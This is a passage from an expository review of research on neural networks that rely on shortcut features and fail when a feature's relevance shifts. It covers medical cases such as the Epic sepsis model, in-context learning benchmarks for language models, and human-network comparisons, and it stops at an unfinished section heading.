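Even with some helpful examples, a new last layer can favour the old feature because it is stronger. Training usually penalises large weights in proportion to their squares. In the insect example, the weight of 40 on antennae incurs 100 times the penalty of the weight of 4 on wings, although both have the same effect on the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general form. If v is the effect of one independent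 direction in the network's activity and λ is the variance along that direction, the penalty is proportional to

v² / λ

They also showed that without any explicit penalty, gradient descent ends up with a similar bias when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

*Whitening* removes this bias by rescaling the activity of the last internal layer so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe by 13.5 percentage points, even though the probe's training data still contained the background shortcut and had no background labels. This is further evidence that the network contained useful bird features that an ordinary last layer made little use of because they were weak.

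Whitening works only if the strong features are the wrong ones. It also helped with hair colour, but made no reliable difference on the sentence pairs, where the shortcut is negation words such as "never". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature, and that a classifier may need it to judge some sentences.

Lampinen and colleagues investigated why some features are stronger than others. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to give two separate answers. The easy answer copied one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new examples, so both features were equally important to the task. The researchers measured a feature's strength by how much of the variance in the last internal layer they could predict from that feature alone.

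The easy feature was far stronger. The networks learned it almost immediately, but its strength kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Because a network can represent the hard feature in several ways, they also tried counting every pattern of the four inputs as part of it, and the gap closed. Both the order of learning and the complexity of a feature therefore seem to affect its strength.

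Networks tend to learn simple shortcuts early, so a finished network is likely to represent them strongly. But a network doesn't necessarily use a feature more because it represents it more strongly. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the networks appeared to respond only to the easy feature, although they answered the hard question perfectly. Someone inspecting a deployed model this way could wrongly conclude that a weakly represented feature was missing.

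### When earlier layers are part of the problem

Retraining the last layer only partly corrects a network's reliance on texture. When a picture's shape and texture suggest different objects, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this figure to 34% by retraining the last layer on pictures without their normal texture. A network trained only on such pictures from the start classified by shape 81% of the time.

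Le and colleagues looked for similar limits in a medical task. They trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs in which nearly half the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and no malignant case did. For the retraining and test sets, they pasted patches into some of the malignant pictures. Retraining the last layer had very different effects on the four groups:

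| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining improved accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the group with the lowest accuracy at first. But much of that gain may come from the model classifying more lesions as malignant in general, which would also explain the losses on benign lesions. The original training set had more than seven benign pictures for each malignant one, whereas the retraining set was balanced.

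The table also gives little evidence that the patch caused the original errors on malignant lesions, because the network did equally badly with and without it. After retraining, the network was more accurate on both kinds of lesion when a patch was present, so it had probably not stopped using the patch. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, and the new layer may have learned to tell them from real ones.

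To examine the inputs to the last layer, Le and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture activated individual units. Some units responded to the patch and others to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Changing the last layer's weight on such a unit changes the influence of both features together. This would explain why retraining left some reliance on the patch, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and they caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

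Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured the contribution of each part of a network. They divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained them on clean pictures, where the background was random, or on skewed ones, where it almost always matched the bird. They also built mixed networks, in which the early blocks learned from one kind of picture and the later blocks from the other. All of them then classified clean test pictures, which gave two measures for the early blocks:

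forgetting = error(early skewed, later clean) − error(all clean)

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early clean, later skewed)

*Forgetting* is the error that remains because the early blocks have lost information about the bird. *Encoding* is the error that disappears when the early blocks have not learned to emphasise the background.

An 18-layer network had an error of 2.1% on Waterbirds after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Training only the last layer on clean pictures removed about two thirds of the added error, which implies a remaining error of about 7%, more than three times that of the clean network. Across the four types of network tested, the last layer accounted for 67% to 80% of the forgetting on Waterbirds, and most of the rest came from the block just before it.

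Training the last layer on skewed pictures did almost no harm when the first five blocks had learned from clean ones. So although changing the last layer repairs most of the damage, a badly trained last layer causes that damage only if the earlier blocks have already made the background easy to use.

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this as early layers encoding the shortcut and later layers forgetting the better feature. The order is only approximate. In an experiment with faces, where gender was the shortcut for predicting hair colour, most of the encoding happened in the block just before the last layer.

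These results limit Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. On the standard version of Waterbirds, the retrained network's worst-group accuracy was about as high as that of a network trained on balanced pictures, so little was left to repair. Tsoy and Konstantinov used smaller networks and a stronger shortcut, and they measured average error. Their mixed networks were also trained side by side from the start, whereas a real repair starts with a network that is already trained.

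How a network is trained also affects which features it relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained the same kinds of network on the same data at different learning rates. Higher rates generally made the networks rely less on the shortcut and more on the better feature, until training became unstable. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues' networks ignored the box after fine-tuning at a large learning rate.

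Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates quickly make a network confident, so its mistakes on exceptions to the shortcut dominate the training error. Suppose one example in ten is an exception and the network always follows the shortcut. If its score for the shortcut's answer is 1, the exceptions produce about 32% of the total error. If the score is 5, they produce about 99%, and nearly all the pressure on the weights is against the shortcut. Two deployed models with the same design and training data could therefore differ in how easy they are to repair.

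### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It calculates a risk score from a patient's hospital record and alerts staff when the score is high. Its first version was a regression with "static coefficients", according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Each input had one fixed weight, much like in a one-layer network after training.

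Fever was apparently the input whose meaning changed. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of bacterial infection, but COVID-19 brought in many patients whose fever had another cause. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a fundamental change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chairs the committee that switched the model off at the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020.

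Nurses there had noticed that the model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital paused it three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the number of alerts had really risen, using records from four health systems:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
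|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The figures confirm what the nurses reported, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the only change had been that patients who would not have set off an alert were gone, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase must have another cause, since the number of alerts also grew. Misleading fevers could be the cause, but COVID-19 patients could also have had high scores because they were seriously ill. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died.

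The model's reliance on fever is also an inference. In a regression, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how much a high temperature adds to the score, but this model is proprietary and neither publication gives the figure. A hospital with access to the model could recalculate the scores from spring 2020 with every temperature set to normal and count how many of the extra alerts disappeared.

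The sepsis model was also unreliable before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes an evaluation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Poor performance after 2020 is therefore not in itself evidence of a relevance shift.

Retraining might have helped by reducing the influence of fever, but the new weights could separate COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis only if another input distinguished them. Such an input may have been missing from the data as well as from the model.

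In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that uses decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays using the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, but it still produced many false alarms.

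Elsewhere, two county emergency departments still used the old version throughout 2023. It caught only 14.7% of their sepsis cases within a six-hour window, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and the median warning came when sepsis began.

### Slower changes in medical data

The pandemic changed hospital data within weeks, but smaller changes can add up over years. To study these, a team working with the news outlet STAT built copies of two commercial sepsis models, including Epic's, and tested them on public hospital records. The team reports in *AI Gone Astray* (2022) that, over a decade, the AUC of a neural network using the same inputs as Epic's model fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. Some of the other copies also got worse.

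This is a clear measurement of lost accuracy, which the pandemic case lacks. But the model tested was a neural network copy of the regression that hospitals used, and the regression's accuracy may have changed differently. Medical care and the way hospitals recorded it both changed over the ten years, and the team investigated both as possible causes of the loss.

Finlayson and colleagues list several ways an input's meaning can change while patients stay the same. American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10, which defines some conditions differently. New blood tests can detect much smaller amounts of troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases. A detectable level is now a weaker sign of heart damage than it used to be, so a model trained on the old tests could overestimate the danger. These two changes are the closest real counterparts to a relevance shift in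 a single feature, but Finlayson and colleagues don't report how much performance any particular model lost in either case.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's web searches, failed to capture the swine flu epidemic. That failure alone does not show that any searches had changed in meaning.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study of networks that learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens in the image, which differed between hospitals. A token can predict pneumonia if one hospital in the training data has many more cases than another. Relying on the token causes errors at a hospital with different tokens or a different rate of pneumonia.

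Moving a model to another hospital changes more than the tokens. Finlayson and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that did poorly in hospitals where the rates and types of pneumonia were different. Its errors could come from relying on a shortcut or from types of pneumonia that were rare in its training data. Hiding the tokens in the new hospital's X-rays would help separate these causes, because it would remove the shortcut and leave the disease unchanged.

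## Language models that must adapt within a prompt

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples, instructions or feedback in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt lists 200 labelled insects that fit the wing rule and then 20 that fit the antennae rule, a model that adapts well should sort the next insect by its antennae.

A model may persist in a habit from training, such as using the word "positive" for praise when the examples in the prompt use it for complaints. It may also persist in a rule it inferred earlier in the same prompt. The evidence for that rule stays in the prompt, so the model has to give more weight to the latest 20 insects than to the first 200.

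### Learning unfamiliar games

Models have recently become much better at learning within a prompt. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple visual games on a 64-by-64 grid, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% as of March 2026.

By November, that failure had disappeared. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

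The score depends on speed as well as success. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the credit for each completed level is

(person's number of actions / player's number of actions)²

up to a limit of 1.15, and later levels count for more. A player that finishes every level but needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A very low score can therefore come from slow exploration as well as from failure to finish.

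ARC-AGI-3 does not isolate the effect of a relevance shift. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so what a player has learned usually stays useful. A player can also fail by misreading the grid or planning badly. The higher scores show that models can now work out new rules from feedback, which they would need to do after a relevance shift. They do not show that models readily give up a rule that used to work.

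### Rules that change without notice

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tests this more directly, using a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The sorting rule changed after five right answers in a row, and the prompt included all earlier moves and feedback. The score for each rule was 5 divided by the number of guesses the model needed to complete it, or zero if it never did.

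Eleven people averaged 0.78 without such a record and 0.84 with one. When the cards were text descriptions, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. Weaker models had trouble with pictures of cards. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to one the feedback had already ruled out.

A year earlier, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reported that every model it tested was far less accurate than people, and that more practice with a new rule did not help. The best models no longer fail in this way on text. Improvements in the models may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different prompts, and Haznitrama and colleagues cite other early work in which a model was more flexible than people. The test is also well known, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of its hidden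 rule changes.

Models can sometimes switch after a single mistake. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and language models learned a set of responses, and then an unannounced change of context reversed them. In some sessions, both groups answered correctly after one error, even for items they had not yet seen in the new context. But the researchers selected these sessions by accuracy on the trial just after the first error, so the rapid recovery partly reflects this selection.

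Longer sessions with real choices are harder. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave AI agents three groups of tools that could all do the same scheduling work, though only one group functioned at a time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, either B continued to work, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. The agents got no warning, only failure messages. They completed these shares of the turns that followed:

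| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they needed the tools in group C. Those tools had failed whenever an agent tried them in the first 40 turns, so the models' neglect of them looks more like learned inattention than persistence with B.

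GPT-5.5 usually completed the work, but it kept calling tools that failed. After the return to A, only 52% of its calls went to the group of tools that worked, and after the switch to C, only 25% did. The share was also 52% when nothing had changed, which means that many of the failed calls were hedging unrelated to the switch. The test did not penalize failed calls.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by taking the share of its calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplying these shares together. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models hardly improved. The stronger models could evidently track the change but did not act on it consistently without the instruction.

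A model can also stay with an option for too long even when it can easily find a better one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players fill nets with animals whose values sometimes jump. Switching to a more valuable animal means giving up a partly filled net. People stayed with their current animal for too long, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Once it switched, GPT-5 chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did.

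### Assumptions that stop holding

Agents that work on computers rely on many assumptions from training, such as where files belong and how a program behaves. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that an agent had solved and changed one thing its solution depended on. For example, the folder where it saved its work might no longer accept files. The goal stayed the same and a solution still existed, but nobody told the agent about the change.

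GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one collection of tasks, from 93.2% to 71.7% on another, and from 88.8% to 79.7% on a third. Across seven models, the average falls on the three collections were 31, 26 and 16 percentage points. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the largest fall, from 78.6% to 29.4% on the first collection.

To test whether the altered tasks just required more work, Singh and colleagues also told the agents what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising the problem, even though the agents often came across evidence of it. Weaker agents tended to repeat what had failed and then stop early. Extra training on altered tasks helped agents with new altered tasks. The researchers kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so their figures do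 not measure how often such changes cause agents to fail in ordinary use.

One failure is often not enough reason to change course. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle in which the right amount of evidence is known exactly. A player faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. On a changed chest, only the hammer works. If a share ν of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after the key has failed k times, is

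π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

When ν is 5%, π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer succeeds with probability π, and trying the key again succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 44%, which happens after the second failure.

The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games by a player who switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The models copied this closely, giving the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for escaping the room, then lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%. This made the models more decisive in both directions rather than more stubborn, even though most of the rewards came from using the key.

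When the original games showed a timely switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, however, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the hammer's already small probability fell by between a quarter and a half. Like Anna in the bee task, these models seldom tried the option that would have shown their choices to be wrong. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. The largest models in the study had only 85 million weights, so the exact thresholds may not apply to commercial models.

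### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

A language model can respond to a famous puzzle as it learned to in training, even when someone has changed the question. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) edited 30 riddles so that the plain answer to each became correct. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick.

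Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The more of a riddle the models could recite from memory, the better they did on the original and the worse they did on the altered version, which suggests that they were repeating a learned answer rather than struggling with riddles in general.

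The comparison with people is uneven because the models answered with their reasoning modes off, whereas people had no time limit. Each person also saw three riddles of each kind, which may have suggested that some had no trick, while the models were given each riddle separately. A question like "What do you call a fly with wings?" also sounds like the start of a joke. Still, even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, so not every model failed in this way.

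*BrainBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with everyday advice. Models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. An earlier collection, in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), used well-known puzzles that people had edited to be trivial. The editors were told to check that large models still gave the old answer, so failure rates on these puzzles are weak evidence of how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

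In medicine, the usual answer is often a common diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms. *MedEinst* (2026) cites 2025 work in which medical models relied on such statistical shortcuts, and tests for the same weakness with cases altered so that the details point to a different diagnosis. Reasoning models still made these mistakes. Some missed the decisive evidence, and some reasoned too little. Others reasoned at length but only to justify a wrong first guess, so more reasoning is not a complete remedy.

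These puzzle and medical results all come from models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen substantially, so the results may overstate the problem in the newest models.

### Examples with reversed labels

In the oldest of these tests, the examples in the prompt contradict the usual meaning of their labels. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, showed models 16 examples per label with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". They graded answers by the normal labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

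When the labels in the prompt were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the ordinary labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 models, with up to 175 billion weights, fell only to about 50%, having stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings without adopting the new ones. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions with extra training to follow instructions never fell below chance. That training had strengthened their use of the labels' ordinary meanings.

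Training on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols reversed this effect, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). The models became better at following reversed labels, although none had appeared in that training. Small models can still fail even with hundreds of examples, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

*A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) suggests that more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, also combine the examples with what they learned in training. The models had to predict properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The findings suggest that knowledge from training may bias the predictions toward relationships that scientists have already established. Peptides are a weaker test than film reviews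 of whether models stick to what they learned in training, because a model probably has no strong expectations about most peptides.

A model can improve after seeing more examples or feedback without learning from their content. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts and the rewards those attempts had earned. The models improved, but almost as much when the researchers reversed the rewards, randomised them or left them out. Card sorting is a better test of learning from feedback, because the model can work out the new rule only from the feedback.

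### Overridden or lost

Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so the old behaviour returns once the examples are removed. While the examples are present, the tendency learned in training might have no effect on the answer, or it might still influence the answer but be outweighed by a stronger influence.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both influences in four Qwen3 models. Each prompt contained twelve labelled sentences, for instance about animals or food. In one version the labels had their normal meanings, and in the other they were exchanged. The *margin* is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the answer that fits the examples than the other answer. With normal labels, the examples and the word meanings favour the same answer, so their influences add up. With exchanged labels they oppose each other:

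normal margin = examples + meanings

exchanged margin = examples − meanings

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the influence of the examples, and half the difference is the influence of the meanings:

| Weights in the model | Normal margin | Exchanged margin | Influence of examples | Influence of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
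| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The largest model follows swapped labels best, even though the labels' old meanings influence it more than any smaller model. It succeeds because the influence of the examples grows faster with model size. If that influence fell by a third, from 3.90 to 2.60, the model would follow the old meanings instead.

Gao and Gao also found attention heads that reduce the influence of the meanings. When they disabled such heads one at a time, that influence rose, and the increases totaled 1.7 in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. So the models override their earlier reliance on the meanings partly by suppressing it. This evidence comes directly from inside the networks, but only for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

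*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when models were instructed to avoid a concept, linear probes could still detect it in their internal activity, even when the models left it out of their answers. This is weaker evidence about old habits, because the instruction itself may have put the concept there.

Knowledge from training can also survive when the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight examples that all had the label "cat", then a description of a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion weights chose "dog" at most 12% of the time. (A learner might reasonably conclude from such examples that the answer is always "cat".)

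In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu translated each layer's activity into the answer it favoured. The middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, but by layer 14 of 16 the model had switched entirely to "cat". Replacing five layers' activity with activity from a prompt with balanced labels undid 89% of the effect, so the later layers had overridden an answer the model had already computed.

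## Direct comparisons of people and networks on the same task

People and networks can have similar difficulty after a relevance shift without sharing a mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger if practice changed both internally in the same way, for example by reducing the effect of an irrelevant feature on their internal activity. Researchers can measure this directly in a network but usually have to infer it in people.

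Researchers can also change the training of people and networks in the same way and compare the effects. If a new order of examples helps both, the similarity is less likely to be a coincidence, especially if the network predicted the effect without being fitted to the new human data.

### Moving dots whose colour becomes useful

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, compared 99 people with 99 very small networks. The people watched a cloud of moving dots, all orange or all purple, and pressed one of two keys. They had to learn from feedback which two directions of movement went with each key. Colour was random for the first 400 trials, but for the next 400 each colour always went with one key. Participants were not told about the change, and movement continued to predict the answer, so the experiment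 tests learned inattention rather than persistence.

Only some of the dots moved together, which made many trials hard. When 5% or 10% did, people were right only about 60% of the time, so using colour could help them a lot. The moving dots themselves were coloured, so anyone judging the movement was also looking at the colour.

To find abrupt switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a rise as a switch if it was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched, after 130 trials on average. Thirty-nine of them said afterwards that they had used colour, as did 18 people without an abrupt rise, some of whom may have learned gradually.

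Among the networks, 46 of 99 switched abruptly, after 175 trials on average. The delays ranged from almost none to about 300 trials in people and from about 100 to 400 in networks. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists sudden improvement among the properties of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how networks train. The dots experiment shows that gradient descent can produce at least this property.

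### How a closed gate delays the switch

Each network has one input for movement, xₘ, and one for colour, x꜀. Each input passes through a weight w and a gate g:

output = gₘ × wₘ × xₘ + g꜀ × w꜀ × x꜀ + noise

The sign of the output determines the network's answer. The correct output is +1 or −1, and the error is the correct output minus the actual one. After each trial, the colour weight and gate change as follows:

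change in w꜀ = α × error × g꜀ × x꜀ + noise

change in g꜀ = α × error × w꜀ × x꜀ − α × λ × (sign of g꜀) + noise

The learning rate α is 0.6. Apart from the noise and the λ term, these are the updates for a product of two weights, and they make learning slow when both weights are small. The λ term comes from a penalty on the gate's absolute size, the same kind that Galdo and colleagues used to model filtering in people. It pulls the gate toward zero with the same force whatever the gate's size.

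While colour is random, the penalty keeps its gate near zero. Once colour predicts the answer, the gate can open only if errors push harder than the penalty pulls, as in the filtering model. The colour input has a size of about 0.22, and λ is 0.07. If movement gives no useful information and the output is near zero, the error has a size of 1. The gate then opens only if

0.22 × size of w꜀ > 0.07

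which means that the colour weight must exceed about 0.32. If movement has already removed half the error, the weight must exceed 0.64.

The colour weight starts at 0.01, and errors hardly change it because its update is multiplied by a gate near zero. It therefore grows mainly through random noise, which is added at each update with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over the 800 trials before colour becomes useful, noise alone would typically move the weight by about 1.4 (0.05 × √800), but in some networks the weight moves much less. When colour became useful, the colour weight had an average size of 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. The colour gates were equally small in both groups.

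Löwe and colleagues call these hidden weights "silent knowledge". The name is misleading for the period before the change, because colour was random then and the weights could not encode which colour went with which key. A large weight, positive or negative, only makes the gate respond more strongly once there is something to learn.

Experiments on the networks support this explanation. When Löwe and colleagues made the weights of 99 new networks as large as those of the networks that had switched, the share that switched rose from 46% to 71%. Without noise in the updates, no network switched. Adding noise only to the colour weight and gate restored the switches, but adding it only to the movement weight and gate did not. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

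The form of the penalty also matters, because a penalty on the square of the gate weakens as the gate shrinks. At a gate of 0.01, its pull is only 0.0007, which a colour weight slightly above 0.003 can overcome. Networks with this penalty still improved abruptly, but neither they nor networks with no penalty reproduced the widely varying delays or the failure of some learners to switch. Both kinds performed better on the task than the networks that resembled people, because they all began using colour sooner.

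The penalty can also make networks inattentive to a feature they had been using. By the end of training, the movement gate averaged 0.2 in the networks that had switched and 0.5 in the rest. Movement was still useful, but colour had removed much of the error that had kept the movement gate open.

This explanation is convincing for the networks, but the evidence that it applies to people is weaker. The share of networks that switched rose from none to all as the experimenters increased the noise, so the similarity between the 46 out of 99 networks that switched and the human figure is not independent evidence. Each network was also paired with a person who had been equally accurate before colour became useful, but networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched. This is expected if switching depends on random noise, but it means that the model cannot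 predict who will switch.

*N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered study in which 90 people did a similar task before and after a 20-minute nap. Those who reached N2 sleep were more likely to have a sudden insight, but the lighter N1 sleep had no such effect. One idea behind the study is that sleep weakens connections in the brain, much as the penalty shrinks the networks' gates. But a stronger penalty made the networks less likely to switch, so the sleep result does not straightforwardly support the model.

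### Ordering examples from simple to complex

The networks in the bug experiment by Rubruck and colleagues were more ordinary, with an internal layer of 32 units and no separate gates. Each network trained on the same sequence of bugs as one of the 207 people. The task had five blocks of 48 trials, with exceptions to the one-feature rule arranged in one of three orders. In the mixed order, every block had 12 exceptions. In the simple-to-complex order, the blocks had 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the complex-to-simple order reversed this. Every learner saw 60 exceptions in total.

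A final test without feedback showed which strategy each learner was using:

| Order of examples | People using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Mixed | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Complex to simple | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

The simple-to-complex order succeeded even though starting with a one-feature rule might be expected to teach learners to ignore the other features. A likely reason is that half the bugs in the last block were exceptions, so the rule alone was then no better than guessing. In the mixed order, the rule still worked three quarters of the time. No bug changed category, so the change across blocks was a covariate shift that made an incomplete rule increasingly inaccurate.

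Recent practice with exceptions could also explain the advantage. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network one more block in the mixed proportions. The advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

### Compression in networks

Rubruck and colleagues propose that learning the simple rule compresses a network's internal representation, and that the simple-to-complex order helps to reverse this. They measured compression with the *participation ratio*:

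participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the internal activity along its i-th independent direction. Like the effective rank, it is roughly the number of directions that the activity uses. After the first experiment, the average was 2.37 with the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 with the mixed order. This is a small difference, but networks with higher ratios also tended to classify the exceptions better (r = 0.70).

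A second experiment, with 1,027 people and again one network for each, varied the amount of compression before the task with exceptions. The people and networks first learned to sort bugs of another colour, using either a single feature or an XOR rule that combined two. The networks' participation ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the XOR task. All the learners then did the task with exceptions, in either the mixed or the simple-to-complex order.

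If compression is what the better order helps to overcome, that order should help most after the one-feature task. It did so in both people and networks:

| Earlier task | People using rule and exceptions in last block, mixed order | Same, simple-to-complex order | Networks' gain on exceptions from better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 42% | 79% | 5.1 points |
| XOR of two features | 51% | 73% | 1.8 points |

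To test whether the internal layer was responsible, Rubruck and colleagues froze it at its random starting weights and trained only the output weights. The participation ratio was now 3.36 after either earlier task, and the better order raised accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points in both cases. The effect of the earlier task had disappeared, which is good evidence that it depends on changes in the internal layer. (The frozen networks also started with weights 100 times as large, to stop noise from overwhelming their activity, so the comparison changed two things at once.)

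The same control weakens the broader claim that a simple-to-complex order works by reversing compression. Networks with a frozen layer cannot compress or expand that layer's representation, yet they gained more from this order than ordinary networks did. The order must also help in another way, perhaps because frequent exceptions late in training produce more errors to learn from.

### Compression inferred in people

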